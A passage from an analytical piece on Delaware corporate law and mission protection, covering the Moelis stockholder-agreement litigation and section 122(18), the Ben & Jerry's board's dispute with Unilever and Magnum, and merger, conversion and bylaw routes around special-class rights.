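The same veto can therefore be valid in one contract and invalid in another. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down founders' approval rights over major transactions but said that similar rights could well be valid in a commercial agreement. MPower's agreement with its two lenders would have been hard to classify under this approach. The funds had lent the company money, but choosing the board and vetoing managers goes well beyond what a lender needs to get repaid.

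Moelis & Company also argued that its founder had never used his approval rights. Laster took this as evidence that the rights worked. Directors may never make a proposal they expect to be refused, and "the best deterrents are never used". The Reuters trustees' warning to Rupert Murdoch reportedly worked similarly. A mission holder would welcome that effect, but it makes the holder's influence hard for outsiders to see.

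The three surviving terms were useful to Moelis because he still had 40.4% of the votes. If everyone voted, a rival slate would have needed about 84% of the remaining votes to beat his candidates. A trust with one share gains much less from a right to propose candidates, since the other stockholders can vote them down. But stockholders may make contracts about how they vote their own shares, so founders could promise to vote for the trust's candidates, which would help only while the founders had enough votes to elect them.

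Moelis could have avoided the problem by putting most of his rights in the charter. Laster pointed out that even in 2024, the board could have issued Moelis a single "golden share" of preferred stock with vetoes and the right to appoint directors. The charter already authorised the board to set the terms of new preferred stock, and those terms would have become part of the charter once filed. Laster conceded that some people might find it bizarre for the law to forbid one method and allow another with much the same result.

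### What section 122(18) allows

Delaware's legislature acted within five months. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review* groups the new section 122(18) with other "Market Practice Amendments", which passed in July 2024 and took effect on August 1. Despite section 141(a), a company may now make a contract with a current or prospective stockholder in which it promises:

- not to take specified actions;
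- to get the approval of a named person or body before taking them;
- that the company, its board or its directors will do, or refrain from doing, specified things.

The company must receive at least the minimum consideration that its board sets. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Here, a stockholder's agreement to do something, or not to do it, can be enough without any payment.

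A term is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter. The second limit has an exception for rules on where stockholders may sue. The section also leaves fiduciary duties in place, so stockholders can still sue directors who act disloyally in signing such an agreement or in deciding whether to honour it.

A trust with a single share can use section 122(18). The section does not cover a governance contract with a charity that owns no shares and does not plan to acquire any, so that contract would still have to satisfy the older cases on section 141(a).

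### The argument over market practice

The ABA Legal Opinions Committee (2024), a group of American business lawyers, described the amendment as partly intended to protect common governance practices. USLAW's *Physics 101 Meets Delaware Corporate Law* reports significant pushback against the Moelis ruling from businesspeople and lawyers. Investors who had relied on contractual veto rights had good reason to want them honoured.

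It is less clear how common the agreements were. Laster had found that relatively few companies used them, though the number was growing. In *Moelis and Private Equity in the Public Market*, Clayton, Shobe and Shobe complain that legislators, lawyers and academics all made claims about market practice without citing data on who used these rights.

By that account, opponents of the change thought such rights undermined Delaware's tradition of board control. Laster made a sharper version of this objection in his ruling. Companies often invoke section 141(a) to reject proposals from ordinary stockholders that would tie the board's hands. If they can also sign the board's powers away to a favoured insider, the section protects the board only from stockholders without a special deal. Supporters can answer that the board chooses to sign the contract, while stockholders would impose a proposal on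 it. But a board that a founder controls before a listing has little reason to refuse the founder such a contract, which also binds later directors.

In a LinkedIn post, *The Apotheosis Of A Footnote*, Laster also attacked the consideration requirement. He traced the idea to footnote 48 of a 2008 article co-written by a critic of his ruling, and said no court had ever used it. The requirement would exclude very few agreements, since even Moelis's, which was not part of a commercial bargain, included what Laster called a "peppercorn" of consideration.

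Not all academics opposed the agreements. Four law professors filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling (Law360, *Law Profs Urge Del. Reversal Of Chancery's Moelis Ruling*). Moelis & Company told the court that the speed of the amendment showed such agreements had always been lawful (Bloomberg Law, *Moelis Claims Invalidated Pact Was Always Legal in Delaware Law*, 2025). This inference is weak because a legislature can also act quickly to change a rule it dislikes.

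### How the Supreme Court decided the appeal

The firefighters' fund bought its shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor, that the fund had waited too long (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court applied laches, a defence against people who delay unreasonably before suing.

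Laches, a defense based on the challenger's delay, does not apply to a void term, which never had any legal effect. Laster had held that the invalid terms were void. The Supreme Court held that they were at most voidable, and so in force until successfully challenged. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) quotes the court's new test, under which a term is void only if the company had "no lawful means" of achieving the same arrangement. Moelis & Company could have put every disputed term in its charter, so none was void, and the fund's delay defeated its claim.

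The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a). It also avoided discussing section 122(18) in substance, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the decision to make similar challenges harder in practice. In May 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the *Wagner* ruling on the same ground.

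Laster had to apply the new test in *Goosehead*, a case about an insurance company whose founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, had a similar agreement. They and some early investors could name candidates for most of the board and veto major decisions as long as they held at least 10% of the stock. In September 2022, the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer. The shares fell by more than 21% in a day, a loss of over $243 million in market value, and a stockholder sued.

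In the settlement, the founders' group gave up its veto over hiring and dismissing senior officers. The board can override the remaining vetoes if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it to, normally after giving the group notice and a hearing. Laster approved these terms in June 2026.

A mission holder should be wary of that kind of override. Directors of an ordinary corporation who receive a very high bid could argue that their duty to stockholders requires them to ignore the veto, just when the mission holder needs it. Directors of a PBC would find that harder to argue, because they must also weigh the public benefit.

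Laster interpreted the Supreme Court's reasoning to mean that a charter may require one holder's advance approval for almost anything, including mergers, and that courts need not ask whether a long list of required approvals leaves the board with a meaningful role. He also inferred that a charter term can modify the directors' fiduciary duties. If he is right, the limits on section 122(18) are less strict than they appear, because a company can promise by contract most of what its charter could contain.

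The new section did not apply to *Moelis*, *Wagner* or *Goosehead*, because the legislature exempted pending lawsuits. MPower signed its agreement in March 2025, after the section took effect, so its lenders' consent rights have much firmer legal support than Moelis's had in 2014.

### Charter or contract for a mission holder

Since a company can now grant a veto either way, the choice depends mostly on what happens later.

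| | Special class in the charter | Stockholder agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone, because the company files it with the state | The public, if a listed company discloses it; a private company may keep it confidential |
| Who can create it | The board and stockholders, or the board alone if the charter already lets it issue such shares | The board and the holder |
| Who can amend it | The board and stockholders, with a class vote on adverse changes | The parties, normally all of them |
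| What happens after a breach | A court can set aside an action that lacked the required consent | The holder can seek damages or a court order |
| What happens on transfer | The right passes with the share unless the charter restricts it | The right passes only as the agreement allows |

Publicity helps a mission holder because employees, customers and journalists can complain when they see the company weakening a protection they know about. Laster cited law professor Jill Fisch's argument that charters make unusual arrangements more visible and let courts and legislators clarify what is allowed. Contracts can also be public, though. Moelis & Company described its agreement in its prospectus, and nobody disputed that investors had notice of it.

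A contractual veto can be harder for stockholders to remove than one in the charter. They can amend the charter with the necessary votes, although a class veto over amendments may make this impossible in practice. Unless the contract provides otherwise, nobody can change it without the veto holder's consent, however many stockholders want to. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Moelis* called this the "Dead-Hand Problem".

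But the company and the holder can also weaken an agreement without anyone else's consent. If a trust's trustees had grown too close to the managers, they could give up a veto in private. Removing the same veto from a charter would take a stockholder vote and a public filing. Stockholders might approve the change, but the public would at least find out about it.

Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) suggests a compromise in which the charter refers to the terms of a separate agreement. This makes later amendments easier, which may suit a founder who expects to renegotiate but is probably wrong for a trust meant to last for decades.

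The difference in remedies matters most for a holder with almost no financial stake. Suppose a trust owns one $10 share and has a contractual veto over any sale of the company. A buyer offers stockholders $500 million more than the company is worth on its own, and the board accepts without the trust's consent. The trust has lost at most $10, so the threat of damages would not deter the board. To enforce its veto, the trust needs a court order before the sale closes.

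Laster expected courts to enforce governance rights mainly through such orders, because the loss is hard to measure in dollars. Under section 122(18), however, the remedy depends on the law that governs the contract. The agreement should therefore state that damages are inadequate and that the trust may ask a court to stop the sale. If the veto is in the charter, a merger without the class vote is defective, and the trust does not have to prove a loss. Either way, the trust should sue promptly, because delay defeated the firefighters' fund and could defeat the trust too.

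If the company is sold, a contract can protect the mission better than a special share. A merger can convert the share into cash or cancel it unless the charter gives its holder a vote, and a buyer that ends up with all the stock can rewrite the charter. The company's contracts normally survive a merger, although a right that lasts only while the holder owns shares may end when the holder loses them. A mission holder can also ask the buyer to sign a new contract, which the buyer cannot later change alone. Ben & Jerry's relied on this kind of contract when Unilever bought it.

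## Ben & Jerry's independent board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it signed a contract that put an independent board in charge of Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021, the board and the company's owner began to fight over where Ben & Jerry's should sell ice cream and what it could say in public. By January 2026, every independent director had gone.

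### How the 2000 agreement divided power

Unilever paid $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, for Ben & Jerry's, which had annual sales of $237 million. In the announcement, part of Unilever's *Tender Offer Statement* (2000), the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent. Cohen later submitted the full merger agreement to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

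The agreement set up a board of 11. Seven "Class I" directors were members of the old board or people those members picked, and the Class I directors would nominate their own successors each year. A company called Meadowbrook Lane named two more directors, Unilever named one, and the chief executive took the last seat.

The board had classes of directors, but no corresponding classes of shares to elect them. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, owned all the stock. It promised to elect whomever each class nominated, and to remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to in writing. The independent directors' seats therefore depended on Conopco voting as it had promised.

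| Subject | The board | Unilever, through Conopco |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | "Primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing it | Must not stop the company from meeting its obligations under the agreement |
| Brand | May block the chief executive's decisions on new products, ingredients, marketing and use of the trademark | No stated role |
| Chief executive | Consulted through a committee of two; mainly decides the part of the bonus tied to social performance | Appoints, pays and dismisses |
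| Annual business plan | Consulted | Decides if they disagree |
| Charitable giving | Divides up a yearly sum | After ten years, may end it if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work is no longer "reasonably acceptable" |
| Finance, operations and everything else | None | Primary responsibility |

The board's only explicit veto protected the brand and applied to actions by the chief executive. Under the social mission clause, the board was to "work together with" the chief executive and had no veto. A veto would also have been of limited use, because the board could have used it only to stop an advertisement, not to publish one.

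In *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the directors say that in the early years the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. The brief also quotes Ronald Soiefer, then a senior Unilever lawyer, who said the board's permanence set the deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

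### The West Bank decision

In July 2020 the board unanimously told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever's appointee voted in favour, according to Ben & Jerry's *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The company announced the decision a year later, and Unilever said at the time that it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

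In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, who already made and sold the ice cream there under licence and would keep supplying the settlements. The directors say nobody consulted them. The agreement gave moral questions to the board and operational ones to Unilever, but it didn't say who decides a question that is both, such as where to sell ice cream. The directors could point to a separate licence from 2000 that required the board's consent to launch products in countries with serious human rights abuses. But Just Food reported that Unilever had already announced that the sale was complete.

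The board sued in July and asked for an injunction. Judge Andrew Carter denied it on August 22 in a three-page decision, according to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales*. The board had argued that Zinger might market the ice cream with messages that contradicted the mission, and that customers would be confused about what Ben & Jerry's stood for. Carter called this harm "too speculative" and said the company had offered no evidence of confusion, according to Food Dive.

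A court will usually stop a deal only to prevent harm that money cannot repair. This test is hard for any mission holder to meet because damage to a company's principles is very difficult to prove in advance.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to "respect and acknowledge" the board's primary responsibility for the mission and to work with the board in good faith. It also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could object to her choices only on reasonable grounds. In 2023 it added $20 million over ten years for Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers.

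### Statements that Unilever blocked

Within a year the two sides were fighting again, this time over Gaza. The directors sued in November 2024, and their complaint lists five statements that they say Unilever stopped:

- a call for a permanent ceasefire, in December 2023;
- support for the safe passage of Palestinian refugees, in May 2024;
- support for the free-speech rights of student protesters, in June 2024;
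- support for a Senate resolution by Bernie Sanders to halt arms sales to Israel, in September 2024;
- a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, on the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change.

They allege that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally if the ceasefire statement went out. They also say Unilever rejected charities the chair had chosen, including Jewish Voice for Peace, for being too critical of Israel.

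Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's. Peter ter Kulve, who ran its ice-cream business, told Mittal in 2024 that the refugee post had coincided with an Iranian missile attack on Israel, and that he was worried about "the continued perception of antisemitism". The defendants argued in court that the disputed statements were partisan and that the board's role was limited. In February 2024 Hein Schumacher, then Unilever's chief executive, had spoken more mildly in public, saying of the board that "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune (2024)).

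Unilever had a commercial interest in what Ben & Jerry's said. It had lost sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries because of anger over the war, and a subsidiary's statements can drive away the parent's customers in markets where the subsidiary sells nothing. The 2000 agreement did not make the board bear any of those losses. But Unilever had accepted that arrangement when it bought an activist brand, and in 2022 it again promised to respect the board's authority over the brand.

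### The chief executive and the Foundation's money

The board approved the statements, but the employees who had to publish them worked for a chief executive whom Unilever could dismiss. The directors allege that in February 2024 ter Kulve told that chief executive, David Stever, to "fix" his board and said, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They also quote a performance review that criticised Stever for "repeatedly" giving in to the board.

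In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it planned to replace Stever within days. *Unilever hit 'new levels of oppressiveness,' Ben & Jerry's claims* (Prakash, 2025) reported the legal complaint that followed. The agreement required only good-faith consultation with the board's committee. The directors say Unilever had decided before the committee existed and then gave them four days to respond. Unilever says it tried to consult them but they refused to take part, and that Stever resigned voluntarily.

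Even if the directors are right, the agreement let Unilever dismiss Stever after hearing their objections. Consulting them in good faith might have delayed his departure by a few weeks.

Unilever could also apply pressure through its charitable funding. The 2000 agreement set the yearly contribution at $1.1 million, multiplied by the growth in prices and in sales volume since 1999. Over 24 years this brought the Ben & Jerry's Foundation more than $68 million, or about $2.8 million a year. But for most of that time Unilever could have stopped paying if it reasonably found the Foundation's work unacceptable. It also had a say over new trustees, and no trustee could disparage Ben & Jerry's, its products or its managers.

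After the directors expanded their lawsuit in 2025, Unilever ordered its first audit of the Foundation in 24 years of funding it, and held back most of a payment until the audit was over. The directors call the audit a pretext and say it found no wrongdoing. They also say that Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025, threatened to end the funding unless trustees accepted term limits and stopped criticising Magnum. In July 2026 the Foundation said the loss of funding had put its operations at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

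### How a term limit emptied the board

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on December 6, 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The directors say Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance.

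Between December 12 and 15, Magnum introduced new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, had to leave at once, and two other directors were also over the limit. The directors say the others faced a new code of conduct that would have let Magnum inspect their phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported on January 23 that six of the eight board members had gone and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

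The directors had also chosen Chris Miller, who used to run the company's activism, to join them. They say ter Kulve called the appointment "excellent news" and rejected it days later under bylaws written after Miller's selection. The defendants say Miller was never properly appointed.

The defendants say the term limit was a lawful application of the company's governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). An owner can normally amend its subsidiary's bylaws, and the 2000 agreement bars any "Ineligible Director" from election. The directors reply that the agreement already defined "Ineligible Director" and set no limit on service. The agreement also said that Conopco "shall not otherwise remove" a director without the written request.

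The directors seem to have the better argument on the wording, because a promise not to remove somebody means very little if whoever made it can declare them ineligible instead. But the seats were empty while lawyers argued about it.

Magnum also justifies Mittal's departure by citing her conduct as chair, which it calls "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports her claim that Unilever threatened to tell the public she was leaving over financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily. Both companies have asked the court to dismiss her case.

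### Who can sue for Ben & Jerry's

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main lawsuit and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that most of them concerned how the company operates. Castel held that neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, but he did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

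This mattered so much because Unilever owned both remaining parties to the agreement once the deal closed. The original parties were Ben & Jerry's, Conopco and a temporary company that disappeared in the merger. The independent board had never been a party, so it had tried to enforce the contract in Ben & Jerry's name.

The directors argued that somebody had to be able to enforce the company's rights, and that the only candidates were Unilever, the chief executive it appoints, and the board. If the board could not sue, they said, Unilever's promises would bind it only when Unilever chose to sue itself. They also accused Unilever of changing its position. While Stever was in charge, Unilever had argued that only it could enforce those rights, but after he left it said the chief executive could too.

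Castel accepted that the agreement's terms were "in tension" because they gave the board authority but limited its power to sue. But he found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing in the company's name was not among them, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026). This reading is defensible because the contract left Unilever everything it did not expressly give the board. It also means that the drafters wrote several pages of duties without giving the people who cared about them a clear way to enforce most of them.

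The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Because they signed the 2022 settlement themselves, they can also sue in their own right over $4.5 million that they say Unilever owes under it, $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for the Palestinian farmers. Magnum, which has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, said the ruling showed that the former directors "had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Just Food).

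Two changes in 2000 would have made the board much stronger. The Foundation could have signed the merger agreement, with an express right to enforce it and a guaranteed budget for lawyers. It could also have held a special share that elected the Class I directors, so that their seats did not depend on Conopco's vote. These changes would have made it harder for Magnum to remove the board's members during a lawsuit, but they would not have given the board control of the staff. Even OpenAI's board, which had the power to dismiss its chief executive, had to take him back in 2023 after employees revolted.

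### What publicity could do

The board controlled neither money nor staff, so its remaining leverage was the ability to embarrass Unilever publicly. Customers bought Ben & Jerry's partly for its politics, so a public quarrel could damage the brand Unilever had paid for. This probably helps explain why Unilever put up with the board for so long. The threat weakens once the owner decides the politics cost more than they earn, or that customers will keep buying the ice cream anyway.

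In June 2026, co-founder Ben Cohen said Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). After the August ruling, Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the fight was about whether the company would keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

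Ten days after the ruling, news came that Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors, with backgrounds in civil rights, free speech and environmental and economic justice (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Under the 2000 agreement, the existing Class I directors were supposed to choose their successors, but the former directors say Magnum had announced that it would appoint independent directors itself. The new directors may still be forceful advocates. At the start of December, Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum while Jochanan Senf, Magnum's chief executive for the brand, ran the business (Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

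## How special-class rights can be removed or bypassed

In the earlier example, a trust's single share elects four of a company's seven directors, and a family with 52.6% of the general vote elects the other three. Suppose the bylaws set the board at seven, and the charter protects the trust with only one sentence, which forbids the company to "amend, alter or repeal" the share's rights without the trust's approval. That sentence stops the company from amending the rights directly without the trust's approval, but Delaware law offers several other ways to remove or bypass them, most of which do not count as an amendment.

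The trust's best protection is its board majority, because nearly every way to remove or bypass its rights starts with a board resolution. But the family's three directors can win a vote if one of the trust's four joins them. One of those four might sincerely believe that a merger or a rescue is right for the company. The trust can remove that director, but only if it finds out in time.

### Amending the charter

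Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code (*Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*) gives a class of shares a vote on any amendment that would "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of that class to its detriment, even if its shares normally carry no vote. An amendment removing the trust's right to elect directors would therefore need the trust's approval, even if the charter did not require it.

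The class vote under section 242(b)(2) covers less than the statute's wording suggests. In 2022, Fox and Snap amended their charters so that stockholders could no longer win damages from the companies' officers for carelessness. Neither company gave its non-voting Class A stockholders a vote on the change. Two of them sued, arguing that the ability to sue officers was one of the "powers" of their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024). It held that the section protects the rights that define a class under the charter, including those the statute supplies by default. Stockholders of every class can sue officers, so the amendments did not remove a right specific to Class A.

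The court relied on *Dickey Clay*, a 1942 case in which a company increased the amount of a senior class of stock. Most of the common stock voted against the change, which put more stock ahead of it for dividends. The court in that case held that the common stock was not entitled to a class vote because its own rights were unchanged and only its position relative to the senior class had worsened. A 1993 case, *Orban v. Field*, applied the same reasoning to new preferred stock that diluted the common stockholders' votes. The trial judge in the Fox and Snap case saw "a lot to be said" for the plaintiffs' reading of the statute, but he thought these two precedents settled the matter, and the plaintiffs did not ask the Supreme Court to overrule them.

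Section 242(b)(2) also gives a class a vote on any increase in its authorised shares, but the charter can waive that protection. If the trust's lawyers left the waiver in the charter, the board and the general stockholders could authorise two more mission shares. The board could then issue both to the family, and the trust would have one vote out of three in its own class. The charter should limit the class to one share and omit the waiver.

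### Why a few words decide the merger cases

Delaware courts treat each section of the corporation statute as independent of the others. A merger that follows the merger rules is valid even if it produces a result the company could not have reached by amending its charter. The Delaware Supreme Court stopped one company from cancelling unpaid preferred dividends by charter amendment in 1936, but let another cancel them by merger in 1940.

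To use this against the trust, the company would create an empty subsidiary whose charter provides for seven directors, all elected by the general vote, and no mission share. The company would then merge into the subsidiary. The merger agreement would convert each ordinary share into an identical share of the new company and the trust's share into $10 in cash. The business would continue with the same staff and name. Section 251, which governs mergers, does not require a class vote.

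The leading case on such clauses, *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1989), arose from Time's purchase of Warner Communications. A Chris-Craft subsidiary held Warner preferred stock, and Warner needed a two-thirds vote of that stock to "amend, alter or repeal" its charter in a way that hurt the holders. The merger would replace the stock with Time preferred, and both sides accepted for the sake of argument that this would hurt Chris-Craft. Chancellor Allen still found no right to a class vote, because the conversion of the shares in the merger caused the harm and the charter amendments were only follow-up changes. He also noted that another clause gave these holders a vote on certain mergers, which showed that the drafters knew how to write such a right.

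Nine years later, the struggling company Avatex planned to merge into an empty subsidiary, Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. Avatex's preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of the new common stock and lose all their special rights. Their clause resembled Warner's but covered any amendment, alteration or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave them a class vote on the merger. A consolidation combines two companies into a new one and ends both old charters, so drafters who mentioned consolidation must have meant the end of a charter to count as a repeal. The merger would also have ended Avatex's charter.

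The protections for investors in Juniper Financial, a credit-card company, lacked those words. Juniper needed $50 million in 2002, and only CIBC, the Canadian bank that already controlled it, was willing to provide the money. CIBC wanted new senior stock in return. The junior preferred stockholders, including the venture-capital firm Benchmark, had a class vote on the creation of senior stock and separate votes on any material adverse change to their rights. Juniper avoided those votes by merging with a shell subsidiary and adopting a new charter as part of the merger. The junior holders' claim in a liquidation fell from about $115 million to $15 million, and the full financing would cut their stake from about 29% to 7%.

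In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Vice Chancellor Noble refused to stop the merger. Benchmark argued that the clause on senior stock in Juniper's charter did not resemble section 242 and drew no distinction between an amendment and a merger. Noble called the argument "appealing and rational" but held that general language was not enough. Juniper had written its charter after the *Avatex* ruling, so its drafters knew which words would cover a merger.

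| What the charter forbids without a class vote | Does the class vote on a merger that ends its rights? |
|---|---|
| Amending, altering or repealing the rights | No (*Warner*) |
| Changing them "by amendment … or otherwise" | No (a 1992 case, *Sullivan v. FLS Holdings*) |
| Amending, altering or repealing them "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger harms the class (*Avatex*) |
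| Any merger | Yes, and on harmless mergers too |

Business Law Today says Juniper's junior investors were "Benchmarked". The courts defend their approach as predictable, since any lawyer can look up the right words. That is reasonable for venture-capital firms, which negotiate such clauses every month, but harsher on a mission trust, which may get one chance to negotiate a charter and then have to live with it for decades.

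The hypothetical trust's sentence matches the first row, so the trust would lose. Adding the words from *Avatex* would protect it against the shell merger but might not stop a reorganisation that leaves the old charter unchanged. When United Parcel Service reorganised in 1999, it put a new parent company above the old one. The old charter required a supermajority to amend or delete one of its articles, but the court held that the reorganisation had technically done neither. If the hypothetical company did the same and left the trust's share in the old company, the trust would elect four of seven directors of a subsidiary, while the family elected the whole board of the new parent. A better clause would require the trust's vote on any merger or reorganisation unless the trust receives an equivalent share in whichever company becomes the ultimate parent.

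The clause should also use the word "vote". A parent with at least 90% of a subsidiary's voting stock can usually absorb it without a stockholder vote. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Upholds Short Form Merger With Odd Vote* describes a 2007 case in which a minority investor had the right to "consent" to mergers. The court held that a right to consent is not a right to vote, and let the merger stand.

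### How CBS tried to dilute its controller

In 2018, National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, had about 79.6% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS but only 10.3% of the equity. Shari Redstone wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which the family also controlled. On May 13, a committee of independent CBS directors decided that the merger would be bad for the other stockholders. Its members feared that Redstone would replace them and push the deal through.

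CBS's directors planned to issue a dividend of voting shares to every stockholder, including holders of the non-voting class. Each stockholder's stake in CBS would stay the same, but National Amusements' share of the votes would fall to about 17%. The directors made the dividend conditional on court approval and asked for an order to keep Redstone from interfering before the board met on May 17.

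About an hour before the hearing on May 16, National Amusements told the court that it had used its votes to change CBS's bylaws. Any dividend would now need the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. This meant 13 of CBS's 14 directors would have to agree, and National Amusements had designated three of the 14.

In *CBS Corporation v. National Amusements, Inc.* (2018), Chancellor Bouchard of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that the directors had a plausible claim that Redstone had breached her duties, but he refused the order they sought, which he said no court had ever granted. If Redstone abused her control, the court could later set aside the bylaw, reverse the removal of directors or deal with an unfair merger. *CBS not entitled to halt controlling shareholder's efforts to force Viacom merger* (Leisinger, 2018) notes that precedent also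 supported a controller's right to protect its control in advance. *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) reports that the two sides later settled. The litigation therefore left open whether a board may dilute a controller in this way.

The same dividend could leave the family without a majority of the general vote, but it would barely affect the trust, whose share would still elect four directors.

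A bylaw change like the one at CBS is a bigger threat to the trust. Section 141(b) lets the bylaws raise the number of directors who must approve a decision. Unless the charter prevents it, the family could amend the bylaws by written consent to require six of the seven directors to approve everything the board does. The trust's four directors would keep their seats but could no longer decide anything by themselves. Neither the board nor the trust would get a vote on the change. Bouchard did not decide whether the CBS bylaw was valid. A court might well find the family's version inequitable, but the trust would have to sue first.

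### How courts review such moves

Delaware courts consider whether the law allowed a board's action, and then whether the action was equitable. A merger or share issue designed to bypass special-class rights can therefore be lawful but still fail as inequitable. Benchmark and the Avatex investors also claimed unfair treatment, but the rulings on their class votes did not address those claims.

*Coster v. UIP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2023, sets the test for a board that interferes with a vote for directors or a contest for control. Two stockholders each owned half of a property company and could not agree on its directors. One asked the court to appoint a custodian, and the board feared the company would lose important contracts if one was appointed. The board sold a one-third stake to a long-serving employee, which broke the deadlock and removed the need for a custodian.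 The Supreme Court upheld the sale. Under the test, the board must show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that its motives were proper rather than selfish or disloyal. Its response must also be reasonable and not coerce stockholders or leave them without a meaningful vote.

A board would probably fail this test if it gave the family two extra mission shares just as the trust was about to replace a director, because the trust could never again win a vote in its own class. The directors would have a much better case if they had to raise money within weeks and had tried every other investor.

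Secrecy also counts against a board. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors hid a plan to issue stock that would end a controller's majority. The court thought this significant because he could have removed them if he had known. The trust has a similar power over its four directors, so it could argue that it too deserved a warning. But Bouchard noted another line of cases, beginning with *Mendel v. Carroll*, which leaves open the possibility of a board diluting a controller who is about to exploit the other stockholders. A board might make that argument against a trust it accused of wrecking the company.

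### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can convert into a Nevada company under section 266. Until 2022 this required the consent of every stockholder, including those without votes. By default, it now requires approval from the board and a majority of the voting stock.

The Trade Desk used this route in 2024 to move its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. Its charter required two-thirds of the votes to change certain articles. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, had about 49%, so he was almost certain to win a majority vote but needed much more outside support to reach two-thirds. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024), Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that a majority was enough, because the conversion would end the company's existence as a Delaware corporation and put it under a separate Nevada charter, rather than amend the Delaware one.

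The hypothetical trust's sentence would fail for the same reason, and the Nevada charter would not have to include a mission share. Section 266(k) extends restrictions on mergers to conversions, but only for companies incorporated before August 1, 2022. A newer company should mention conversions explicitly in its charter.

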